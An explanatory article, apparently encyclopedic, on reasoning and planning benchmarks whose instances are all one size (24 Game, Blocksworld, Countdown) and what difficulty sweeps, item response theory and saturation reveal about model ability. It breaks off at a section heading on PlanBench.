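# Reasoning and planning benchmarks with instances of one size, and what they can show about difficulty

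## What is a benchmark with instances of one size?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed collection of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models and track their progress. Benchmarks for reasoning and planning often consist of puzzles, because a puzzle has exact rules and a program can check the answer. Many of these are uniform-size benchmarks, in which all the puzzles have the same size, or nearly so. For example, every arithmetic puzzle may have four numbers, or every block-stacking task may have at most five blocks. A model's score on such a benchmark is its success rate at that size, and doesn't measure how it would do with six numbers or forty blocks.

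### Two small problems

Blocksworld is an old test problem from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find sequences of actions. Blocks stand on a table, alone or in towers, and a single hand moves them one at a time. The hand can lift only a block with nothing on top of it, and can put it on the table or on another block whose top is free. In one example, three blocks start with C on A and B alone on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Six actions are enough: take C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B. A solver that puts A on B before B is on C must undo that step, and a solver that puts B on C straight away leaves A underneath both.

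In the 24 Game, the player must make 24 from four whole numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number exactly once. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), which popularized the game among language-model researchers, gives the example 4, 9, 10, 13. One solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. Each operation turns two numbers into one, so a four-number puzzle always takes three steps, and *Offline Learning and Forgetting for Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) builds this into its answer format.

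Each of these is an *instance*, one problem given to a model. All the instances that share the same rules make up a *domain*, so Blocksworld is one domain and the 24 Game is another. The *size parameter* is the number that sets how big an instance is, which is the number of blocks in Blocksworld and the number of inputs in the 24 Game. The *optimal plan length* is the smallest number of actions that solves the instance, which is six for the Blocksworld instance here and three for the 24 Game instance.

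A solution does not have to be optimal to count. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023), a set of planning tests for language models, includes a four-block instance in which the orange block has to go onto the red one and a yellow block is in the way. Four actions are enough. GPT-4 used six because it also moved the red block to the table unnecessarily, but its plan still counted as correct. Planning researchers mostly score solvers this way, by *coverage*, the number of instances for which a solver finds a valid plan of any length.

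### Planning tasks and the language for writing them

Both puzzles are planning tasks as Katz, Kokel and Sreedharan (2025) define them in *Seemingly Simple Planning Problems are Computationally Challenging*. Such a task has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state, a set of goal states, and a transition relation that gives at most one next state for each state and action. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. In the 24 Game, a state is the collection of numbers still in play. The solution above goes from {4, 9, 10, 13} to {4, 4, 10} to {4, 6} to {24}.

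The standard language for describing planning tasks is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues developed in 1998 for the International Planning Competition. A PDDL description has two files. The domain file lists the kinds of facts that can hold ("this block is on the table") and the available actions, each with preconditions and effects. For instance, to put down a block, the hand must be holding it; afterwards the block is on the table with its top free, and the hand is empty. The problem file names the objects, the initial state and the goal. A program called a planner reads both files and searches for a plan. The planner does not use the meanings of the names, so researchers can replace "block" and "put-down" with random strings without changing the task's structure. This is called *obfuscation*, and it matters for language models because they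 may rely on the familiar words.

In Katz and colleagues' PDDL version of the 24 Game, the problem file sets the size of an instance. The domain file has five actions, four for arithmetic and one that checks whether a single number is left and equals the target. The problem file for the puzzle 3, 4, 5, 6 declares four number objects, their values and the target 24. Changing the puzzle to six numbers requires editing only the problem file and produces an instance of Countdown, the more general game that allows any number of inputs and any target.

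A program called an *instance generator* can write these files. It takes a size and, usually, a random seed, and returns a new instance. Müller, Rudolph and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generating Instance Generators in PDDL Planning* that PDDL has no way to specify which instances are legal, so the generator has to rule out errors such as a block that sits on itself. Their system also rejects instances whose goal already holds at the start and tests whether the goal looks reachable, though an instance can pass that test and still be unsolvable.

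### What happens when the size changes

Tower of Hanoi shows clearly how one setting, the number of disks, can change the length of a solution. N disks of different widths are stacked on one of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a disk on a smaller one. The other N − 1 disks must be on the spare peg before the largest can move, and then they must all move again to get back on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. The rules and the method are the same for any number of disks, but three disks need 7 moves, ten need 1,023, and twenty need more than a million.

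Plan length grows far more slowly in Blocksworld. One can always take every tower apart and build the goal from the table up, using two actions for each block lifted off a tower and two for each block stacked again. With N blocks, this takes at most 4 × (N − 1) actions, or 16 for five blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) also reports 16 actions as the length of the longest optimal plan for PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks, which have at most five blocks.

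In Countdown, each extra number adds only one step to the answer, since N numbers take N − 1 steps, but it greatly increases the number of possible states. With k numbers in play there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair yields at most six results (a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients), so there are at most 3k(k − 1) next states. Four numbers therefore give up to 36 states after one step, 36 × 18 after two and 36 × 18 × 6 after three, for a total of 4,573 including the starting state. For six numbers the upper bound is about 24.7 million, which matches the more than 5,400-fold increase that *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) cites for its six-number version of the game.

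A *difficulty sweep* is an evaluation that raises the size, or some other difficulty setting, step by step and reports performance at each step. Plotting accuracy against the setting gives a *difficulty curve*, and the *threshold size* is the size at which accuracy has fallen to a stated level, usually 50%. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a much-discussed study from Apple, ran sweeps over the number of disks, blocks and two other kinds of puzzle piece. Other sweeps use a setting that isn't a count of objects. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (2026), for example, reports accuracy at six difficulty levels for questions about time.

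*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) gives a current example. Its questions concern Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules, and a generator makes the nets structurally more complex from the easy level to the hard one. In results from September 2026, with each model at the highest reasoning setting tested for it, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96.8% of the easy questions correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.4%. On the hard questions, they scored 41.3% and 77.8%. The easy scores show a *ceiling effect*, meaning they are too close to 100% to distinguish the models. A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, which on PetriBench is about 25%, the score for random guessing.

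### Equal size, equal difficulty, one domain

Size is a property of the instance alone, whereas *difficulty* is how likely a given solver is to fail on it. Difficulty often rises with size, and *Exploring Instance Generation for Automated Planning* (2020) gives the usual view that planning problems become rapidly harder as objects and possible actions increase. This is why many researchers use size as a stand-in for difficulty. But a benchmark can hold either one constant while the other varies, whether its instances come from one domain or several.

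Instances of the same size can differ a lot in solution length or difficulty. With three blocks all on the table and the goal "A on B", two actions are enough, while the three-block task described earlier takes six. The website from which *Tree of Thoughts* took its 24 Game puzzles lists 1,362 of them, all with four numbers, sorted by how long people need to solve them. *Tree of Thoughts* tested models on puzzles 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard for people. The order of difficulty may be different for a language model.

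Tasks of different sizes can also be equally easy for a solver, at least judged by coverage. Corrêa and colleagues generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains and gave them to language models and classical planners. In Miconic, where an elevator carries passengers to their floors, the tasks range from 1 passenger to 470. All three classical planners solved all 45, though the larger tasks may have taken more computing time. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36. In Spanner, a domain about collecting tools and tightening nuts, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved every task, with up to 474 spanners, while LAMA, a classical planner often used as a baseline, solved 15. Whether such a set is easy or hard therefore depends on the solver.

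A benchmark can cover a single domain and still include instances of many sizes. For example, Katz and colleagues generated 100 Countdown instances at each size from 4 to 50. They warn that difficulty does not rise steadily with size over that range, so the results need careful interpretation even when every size is included.

Other benchmarks cover many domains but do not vary instance size systematically in any of them. In *AstroAgentBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give AI agents seven families of space-mission problems, from scheduling satellite observations to designing relay networks. They acknowledge in their limitations section that the benchmark "reports one sampled difficulty regime". Their generators could produce larger constellations and longer missions, but the paper reports no scaling curves and draws no conclusion about how the agents would perform as missions grow.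 Case sizes do vary, from 8 to 1,057 candidate pictures in the photograph-selection family. But each family has only five test cases and one average score, so the published averages cannot show how performance changes with size, and adding another family would not supply that information.

### Why designers settle on one size

The size of a benchmark's instances often comes from the source of its problems. *Tree of Thoughts* collected its 24 Game puzzles from a site for people who play the card game, in which the dealer lays out four cards. Four numbers suited human players, but no one had chosen that size because it would be informative for testing a language model.

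Money is another reason. Wang and colleagues ran five agent systems on 35 cases, for a total of 175 runs of up to two hours each, and name the price of model access as the main obstacle to adding more cases and difficulty settings. A sweep multiplies the number of runs by the number of sizes, and large instances can cost more each. For example, a written-out solution for ten Hanoi disks has 146 times as many moves as one for three.

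Ease of checking is another reason to use small instances, but a weaker one than it seems, because answers to large instances can be easy to check too. For the 24 Game, a short program confirms that the equation is correct, equals 24 and uses each number once. The same check works for fifty numbers, and Corrêa and colleagues had no trouble validating plans of several hundred steps by machine. Finding an instance's shortest plan or counting its solutions in advance takes much more computation as instances grow. Four numbers allow 4! × 5 × 4³ = 7,680 ways of ordering them, placing the brackets and choosing the operators. For six numbers, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* counts 30,965,760. Katz and colleagues tried to count every solution of their Countdown instances and, with ten hours allowed for each, got no further than seven numbers. A designer has good reason to keep instances small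 if they need that kind of information, but not if they only need to tell valid answers from invalid ones.

Reusing the same puzzles also makes results comparable over time, because a difference between two methods' scores cannot then come from the puzzles. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) reuses the collection of 1,362 games for this purpose, and *Multi-chain Graph Refinement and Selection for Reliable Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) takes both its test cases and its list of rival methods from an earlier paper. However, papers can use the same benchmark name for different sets of puzzles. The 2025 paper tests on 95 puzzles and *Tree of Thoughts* on 100, so their percentages do not refer to the same set. Comparability also does not require a single size. Koussios and colleagues generated all 4,800 PetriBench questions from fixed random seeds and released the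 data and generators, so later researchers can put the same questions to new models at all three levels.

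## What can a score at a single size not tell you?

A score at one size is a single point on a difficulty curve, and many curves pass through the same point. The score therefore does not determine the threshold size or the slope of the curve, which is how fast accuracy falls as instances grow.

### Two models with the same score

Let the size of an instance be n, the number of steps in its solution. Model A solves an instance with probability 0.98^n, as if it had a 2% risk of a fatal error at each step. Model B follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100%, falls through 50% at n = 12 and levels off near 0%:

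P(n) = 1 / (1 + e^((n − 12) / 1.336))

The number 1.336 is the curve's scale. A smaller scale would make the fall steeper.

| Instances | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 90.4% | 99.5% |
| 10 steps | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| 20 steps | 66.8% | 0.3% |
| Average over sizes 5, 5 and 10 | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Average over sizes 5, 10 and 20 | 79.6% | 60.5% |

A researcher who tested only ten-step instances would report that A and B tie at 82%. But B is 9 points ahead at five steps, and at twenty steps A solves two-thirds of the instances while B solves almost none. The threshold size is about 34 steps for A and 12 for B.

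One score can't determine a logistic curve, because the curve has two unknowns, its 50% point and its scale, and one score gives only one equation. A logistic curve passes through 82% at ten steps whenever its 50% point equals 10 plus 1.5 times its scale. The 50% point is 12 steps if the scale is 1.336, 17.5 if it is 5, and 40 if it is 20.

One score is enough to determine the whole curve only if the curve's shape is already known and a single number is missing. If accuracy at n steps is p^n, for example, then 82% at ten steps gives p = 0.98 and the rest of the curve follows. Ord proposed a curve of this kind in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), using data from METR, a research organization that measures the size of a task by how long it takes a human. METR's main figure for an AI agent is its *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.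 Ord suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failure per minute of human time, which would make its horizon for 80% success about a third of its horizon for 50%. Model A has this ratio, since its accuracy reaches 80% at 11 steps and 50% at 34. Model B does not, since it reaches them at 10 and 12. Ord later dropped the idea. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, quotes his newer conclusion that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

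For each model, METR (2026) estimates both the 50% horizon and a slope, which it needs to calculate the 80% horizon. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended this method to other organizations' benchmarks, but most of them publish only an overall percentage. METR could not estimate two numbers from one, so in those cases it set the slope to about 0.6, the average on its own tasks. This assumption strongly affects the estimated horizon. By METR's formula, an agent that scores 80% on one-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of about 5 hours if the slope is 0.6, but 2.2 hours if it is 1.2 and 47 hours if it is 0.25.

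A score also doesn't show differences among instances of the same size. Suppose a model scores 82% and then tries every instance again. If it always solves some instances and never solves the others, it will solve 82% of them both times. If it has an 82% chance on each instance, it will solve only about 67% both times. Zhao shows how much information repeated runs can add, and cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of runs were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected if the runs were independent. He also proves that a complete curve of success against task length, with one run per task, can be compatible with a failure risk that rises, falls or stays constant within each task, so a difficulty sweep can show where accuracy falls without showing the cause.

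### Averages over several sizes

Including several sizes does not help much if the benchmark reports only the average score, because the average depends on the mix of sizes. In the table, B has the higher average when the sizes are 5, 5 and 10 steps, but A does when they are 5, 10 and 20. One twenty-step instance for every seven five-step instances is enough to put A ahead, since A's lead at twenty steps is more than seven times B's lead at five. Adding ten-step instances brings the two averages closer but never changes their order.

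*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this. A benchmark score is the average of a model's accuracy at the difficulty of each item, so the gap between two models is also an average, weighted by how many items lie at each difficulty. The paper compares the benchmark's mix of difficulties with a target mix, the one that matters for the intended use, using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the items would have to move along the difficulty scale, on average, to turn one mix into the other. If the gap between two models never changes by more than L per unit of difficulty, switching mixes can change their average gap by at most L times that distance. The ranking cannot reverse if the lead under the target mix is larger than this limit.

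The rule can be applied to models A and B, with size as the scale. Changing the sizes from 5, 5 and 10 to 5, 10 and 20 moves the three instances by 0, 5 and 10 steps, an average distance of 5. The gap between the models changes by up to 17 points per step (L) around n = 12, where B's accuracy falls steeply, so the limit is roughly 85 points. The actual change is 25 points, which is well within the limit but more than enough to reverse the ranking. If both models' accuracy changed gradually with size, L would be small and the ranking would be much less likely to reverse, but a score at one size gives no information about L.

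Sun and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty from the results of many models, then applied their measure to 25 well-known benchmarks. Ten differed from an even spread of difficulties by an average of at least 10% of the range. Sun and colleagues use an even spread as the default because it is the safest choice for someone who doesn't know where on the scale two models differ. They don't consider a skewed mix a fault if it matches the intended use.

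However, their figures cannot show whether a benchmark's range of difficulty is too narrow. They rescale each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, so puzzles of nearly equal difficulty can still look well spread. For instance, a set of logic puzzles that all have seven objects comes out closer to an even spread (0.077) than MATH-500, a collection of varied mathematics problems (0.164).

The same paper also examines gaps, which are stretches of the difficulty scale with no items. In a uniform-size benchmark, every other size is in a gap. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a gap can be undetectable however many times the test is repeated. Suppose training moves model B's 50% point from 12 steps to 14. Its accuracy on twelve-step instances rises from 50% to 82%, but on a benchmark with only five-step and twenty-step instances, its accuracy would change by less than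 one percentage point at either size. Eight of the 25 benchmarks had a gap of at least 10% of their range, and some of those eight had more than a hundred items.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

Floor and ceiling effects limit what a score can show even at the size tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each. GPT-2 was a much better model than the first GPT, but both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. At the ceiling, OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

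The ceiling also affects estimates that draw on many tasks. METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier intervals usually ran from about half the estimate to about double it. METR says this one is wider because its tasks have become too easy for the newest models.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that they no longer reliably separated the leading models. Their definition also requires the leading models to be close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. A benchmark whose leaders are bunched at a low score has only stagnated, and may separate models again after a technical advance such as the arrival of reasoning models. Their index does not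 distinguish these cases, since it measures only how close the top five scores are relative to their uncertainty. A floor and a ceiling can therefore give the same index value, though correcting them requires opposite changes to the size of the instances.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, explains why scores near the middle are more useful. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version called the two-parameter logistic model. A model with ability θ answers an item correctly with probability

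P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success, P, rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. The *information* in an item is a²P(1 − P), and more information means a more precise estimate of ability. Information is highest at P = 0.5, where it equals a²/4. An item has about 60% of that maximum at P = 0.82 but 4% at P = 0.99, so it takes about 25 items at P = 0.99 to match one at P = 0.5.

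A test designer therefore has to trade precision at one ability level against precision across a range. If 100 items all have a = 1 and b = 0, the standard error of the ability estimate, which is one divided by the square root of the total information, is 0.20 for a model with ability 0. For a model with ability 4, which gets 98% of the items right, it is 0.75. Spreading the difficulties evenly, with 20 items each at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, raises the standard error to 0.32 at ability 0 and lowers it to 0.36 at ability 4.

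Tests for people show the same pattern. *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* compares two forms of a number-series test. The form with a wide range of difficulties gave fairly constant information for abilities from −2 to 2. The form with difficulties grouped near the average gave information that peaked clearly at an ability of −0.2. Its maximum information was nearly twice the other form's, partly because it had 34 items instead of 23.

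Instances of one size are not always equally difficult, but the closer they are to equal difficulty, the more a uniform-size benchmark behaves like the grouped test. It measures well while models' ability is near that difficulty and saturates soon after they pass it. Hofmann and colleagues simulated this progression with HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and a model whose ability rose steadily during training. The most informative items were very easy at the start of training and very hard at the end.

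One remedy is to choose each item according to the model's results so far, giving easier items to weaker models and harder ones to stronger models. With ten items per benchmark, this method predicted a model's rank on a related benchmark with an error of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier way of selecting items. The method needs items at many levels of difficulty, which a uniform-size benchmark may not have.

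### The difficulty and slope of a whole benchmark

Ho and colleagues apply a similar statistical model to entire benchmarks. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the same S-shaped function, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope reflects how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. It is steep when they are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

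A single score cannot determine three unknowns, so the method relies on scores from many models on several of the same benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three or fewer. They set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1 to fix the scale, then searched for the values that best reproduced the scores.

On this scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year from 2023, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. No single benchmark could have shown the whole trend, because most saturate too soon. The capability estimates also agreed well with METR's time horizons (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit).

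Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models had scored well on them and most of the data came from the flat bottom of the S-shaped curve. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about equally well, so even this many scores did not settle the curve's shape. One number per model was also not always enough to predict its scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several did worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

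The research group Epoch AI now maintains a capability index based on this work. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on a scale where GPT-5 is at 150. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 145 should score 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, but a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model must gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. A model can therefore get the same score on two benchmarks even though one will saturate much sooner than the other.

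Knowing the slope lets you calculate a margin of error for the capability estimated from a score. *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this for the hardest level of FrontierMath, using a simplified version of Epoch's model. A score of 50% gives a model's capability to within about 0.75 points, and a score of 95% gives it to within about 4. The paper's simple assumption about noise works badly near the ends of the curve, so the figure for 95% is only rough.

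A benchmark's slope describes how scores change from weaker to stronger models on the same tasks. It differs from the slope of a difficulty curve, which describes how one model's accuracy changes as the instances grow. Ho and colleagues use only average scores, so their method cannot recover a difficulty curve if the benchmark's designers did not test or report different sizes.

### Mistakes in both directions

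High scores on small instances can make a model look more generally capable than it is. On five-step instances alone, model B looks almost perfect and better than A. Two real models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, were hard to tell apart on PetriBench's easy questions. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) object to average accuracy on fixed datasets for this reason, and they vary the complexity of nine kinds of puzzle in their own tests.

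A score of zero on large instances can cause the opposite mistake. If a benchmark had only twenty-step instances, B would appear unable to do a kind of task that it completes 99% of the time at five steps. The zero is good evidence that B is unreliable on twenty-step tasks, but it doesn't show at what length B begins to fail, because a model that succeeds half the time at five steps would also score about 0% at twenty.

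The cause of a failure is even harder to infer. Utsho and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually if a model is reasoning and abruptly if it depends on pattern matching. They found abrupt declines and concluded that current reasoning models use brittle shortcuts. But under their formula for Tower of Hanoi, a constant error rate per move also produces a sharp collapse as disks are added. Their sweep across sizes gives much better evidence than a single size about where accuracy falls, but an abrupt fall is weak evidence that brittle shortcuts caused it.

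### When one size is the right choice

Some studies need a fixed size, because an experimenter who wants to isolate another factor has to hold size constant. For example, one can test whether a model depends on familiar words by giving it the same Blocksworld instances with and without obfuscation. If the obfuscated instances also had more blocks, the experimenter could not tell which change had lowered the score. Comparisons of two prompts, models or amounts of computing time need a constant size for the same reason.

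Using one size also gives the most precise comparison at that size for a given number of instances, because chance affects the result less with 300 instances of one size than with 100 at each of three sizes. Sometimes the intended use has only one size. A program for the 24 Game as people play it needs to handle four numbers, so its accuracy with six is irrelevant. In the terms of Sun and colleagues, the benchmark's mix then matches the target mix.

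The choice of size still affects the result. Suppose that obfuscation moves model B's 50% point from 12 steps to 10. At five steps, B's accuracy drops by about 2 points, from 99.5% to 97.7%. At ten steps, the drop is 32 points, and at twenty it is less than one, because B already failed nearly every time without obfuscation. An experimenter who tested only at five or twenty steps might conclude that names hardly affect B's accuracy. A short pilot at several sizes would show where accuracy is well away from both 0% and 100%. The main experiment could then use one of those sizes, though a 32-point drop measured at ten steps would still be a result about ten-step instances.

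## What happened when two popular fixed-size tests were widened?

The four-number 24 Game and PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks are two of the best-known single-size tests of language models. Early 24 Game results made a new prompting method look powerful, and early PlanBench results suggested that language models couldn't plan. Both impressions changed after later studies used new puzzles and a wider range of sizes.

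### The 24 Game and its 74%

*Tree of Thoughts* tested GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from the 24 Game. GPT-4 solved 4% of them with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and 74% with the paper's own method, also called Tree of Thoughts. In this method, the model proposes several next steps from the current numbers, such as 13 − 9 = 4, and then judges how likely each resulting set of numbers is to lead to 24. A program keeps the most promising sets and has the model continue from them.

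A search like this can cover much of a four-number puzzle because there are at most 4,573 states. A fifth number multiplies that maximum by about 60, to 274,381, and a sixth multiplies it by about another 90, to about 24.7 million.

Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, found that the puzzles are also simple by a second measure, called *width*. A width-based planner saves time by ignoring states that contain nothing new. In the 24 Game, the facts about a state are which numbers are in play and how many are left. A puzzle has width 1 if the planner can solve it while keeping only states with at least one fact that no earlier state had. It has width 2 if the planner must also keep states in which every fact is old but some pair of facts is new. With F possible facts and width w, the search takes time on the order of F^w, so it is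 fast when the width is low.

The 24 Game puzzles had an average width of 1.74, and none had a width above 3. The average puzzle had 3,698 states, and the planner could ignore 88.2% of them. Many standard planning domains have similarly low widths. Low width makes the puzzles easy for a planner, though not necessarily for a language model. Hamm and Ajanovic's calculation covers only puzzles with four numbers.

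### New puzzles of the same size

Katz and colleagues published their Countdown study in August 2025 because they thought existing planning benchmarks were inadequate. Countdown has short, exact rules, and a generator can produce far more puzzles than a model could memorize.

They also offer a proof that Countdown is NP-complete. If a problem is NP-complete, a proposed solution is quick to check, but no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The proof does not quite cover the game that people play, because it builds its hard instances from inputs of the form e^x, which are generally not whole numbers, while the paper defines the game with whole numbers. NP-completeness also concerns the hardest instances, so a typical instance with fifty numbers could still be easy.

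The study's generator chooses a set of input numbers and then picks a target that combinations of those numbers rarely produce. Each puzzle has a solution, but a solver is unlikely to find it by luck. Katz and colleagues tested three language models from 2024, one each from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Each model answered directly, with chain-of-thought prompting and with Tree of Thoughts. A puzzle counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded.

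To check whether the choice of puzzles mattered, they ran the same models and methods on the puzzles from *Tree of Thoughts*. Each cell of this table shows the percentage of those older puzzles solved, followed by the percentage of new four-number puzzles solved.

| Method | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6 → 2 | 7 → 2 | 38 → 5 |
| Chain of thought | 8 → 2 | 32 → 7 | 48 → 13 |
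| Tree of Thoughts | 83 → 28 | 90 → 40 | 77 → 20 |

Counting a puzzle as solved if any of five attempts succeeds is generous. With Tree of Thoughts, the average success rate per attempt was 28% to 48% on the older puzzles and 4% to 12% on the new ones.

Katz and colleagues suspect that these drops come from *contamination*, meaning that the test puzzles were in the models' training data. This is plausible because the older puzzles came from a public website. Size cannot explain the drops, because every puzzle in the table has four numbers. Weaker models cannot explain them either, since the same models did well on the older puzzles.

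But the new puzzles also have different targets. In the older puzzles, the target is always 24, which has many factors, so a model can learn to look for 3 × 8 or 4 × 6 without memorizing any particular puzzle. The new targets vary, and the generator selects ones that are hard to reach. The drop may come from a mix of memorized answers, practice with the number 24 and rarer targets, and the study does not separate these effects.

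Cards numbered 1 to 13 give 1,820 different sets of four numbers. The website already lists all 1,362 that can make 24, so researchers cannot settle the question by writing new 24 Game puzzles. They could instead keep the numbers from 1 to 13, change the target to, say, 23, and select puzzles with as many solutions as the originals. If accuracy still fell sharply, rare targets could not be the reason.

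Accuracy can fall even when both the size and the target stay the same. *A Fragile Number Sense* (Rahman and Mishra, June 2025) tested three reasoning models, without letting them run code, on 25 four-number puzzles with the target 24 and then on 25 harder ones. Average accuracy over three trials fell from 85% to 22% for OpenAI's o3, from 86% to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 62% to 32% for DeepSeek R1. With so few puzzles these percentages are imprecise, but the drop for o3 is far too large to be chance. A score on "the four-number 24 Game" therefore depends heavily on which four-number puzzles are in the test.

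### Five numbers and more

In the Countdown study, the best score for any prompting method on new four-number puzzles was 40%. On larger puzzles, with up to ten numbers, every combination of model and prompting method scored below 10%. The models and the generator were the same at every size, so the extra numbers probably caused the drop.

These scores are so close to zero that they show little about how performance changes beyond four numbers. They do not show, for example, whether eight numbers were harder than six for these models. They also cannot show whether changing the puzzles or making them larger lowered scores more. Llama with Tree of Thoughts lost 50 percentage points when the puzzles changed, which left it at 40%. It lost at least 30 more when they grew, but it could not have lost more than 40.

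Most of the errors were answers in the wrong format, steps that used an unavailable number, and calculations that ended on the wrong number. With Tree of Thoughts, the last two kinds made up 67.7% of DeepSeek's errors and about 95% of Llama's and Qwen's. Many of the failures thus came from losing track of the numbers, as well as from failing to find a good combination.

The language models were much more useful in a method called AutoToS, where a model writes the main parts of a search program that then solves the puzzles without further help from the model. Writing the code took fewer than five calls to the model for the whole dataset. AutoToS was the most accurate approach in the study, and every solution it returned was valid. The results on larger puzzles are therefore evidence against particular prompting methods, not against every use of a language model for this game.

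Katz and colleagues also tested AutoToS and ENHSP, a general-purpose planner for problems with numbers, on 100 instances at each size from 4 to 50. Instances became hard at around 8 numbers and easy again at around 20, so the largest were not the hardest for either one. To check whether their own instance generator had caused this, they repeated the test on two other Countdown datasets, made by different methods, and found the same pattern at about the same sizes. They say they cannot explain the pattern.

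One possible explanation is that large instances have very many solutions. The number of ways to order the inputs, place the brackets and choose the operators grows from 7,680 for four numbers to about 280 billion for eight and about 10^39 for twenty. Many of these calculations give the same result, so with twenty inputs, even a target that the generator rarely reached may have a huge number of solutions, and a solver needs only one. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which tests a different kind of language model on Countdown, groups its puzzles by their number of recorded solutions because puzzles with more solutions are generally easier.

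Lacasa and Luque (2012), in *Phase transition in the Countdown problem*, studied random games and found that the probability of winning changes suddenly at a threshold as the set of numbers grows. That threshold concerns whether a solution exists. Katz and colleagues' instances all have solutions, so it doesn't explain why finding one becomes easier after about 20 numbers.

A researcher who widened the test by comparing only instances of 4 and 50 numbers could wrongly conclude that size makes little difference to a symbolic solver, because the hard instances lie between those sizes. Katz and colleagues tested the language models only on sizes 4 to 10, partly to limit the cost, so the study doesn't show whether those models would also have found 30 numbers easier than 10.

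### Newer results on Countdown

No one appears to have published results for the leading models of 2025 and 2026 across a range of Countdown puzzle sizes. Most of the newer results come from small models trained specifically for the game. *Breaking Diffusion* (October 2026) uses 500,000 training puzzles and tests models on puzzles with three, four and five numbers. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 94.1%, 31.9% and 4.3% respectively, so a test of only one size could have made it look nearly perfect or nearly useless. The paper's own model scored 44.4% with five numbers, compared with 7.4% for LLaMA-13B, a much larger model.

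With four numbers, specialized models can now score close to 100%. *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning* (2026) reports 98.9% for a model trained for seven million steps. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40% in Katz and colleagues' study, because the model had special training and could leave some of the input numbers unused, whereas Katz and colleagues require a solution to use them all.

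That difference in the rules can greatly change the length of a solution. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* gives an example with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. One solution is 10 × 50 − 75, which takes two steps and leaves three numbers unused. A solution that had to use every number would take five steps. Two papers can therefore both report results for "six-number Countdown" even though their tasks require solutions of quite different lengths.

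The original four-number test is also still used to compare methods. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (March 2026) reports 81% on 100 puzzles for a search method meant to use fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes.

### PlanBench and the case against planning by language models

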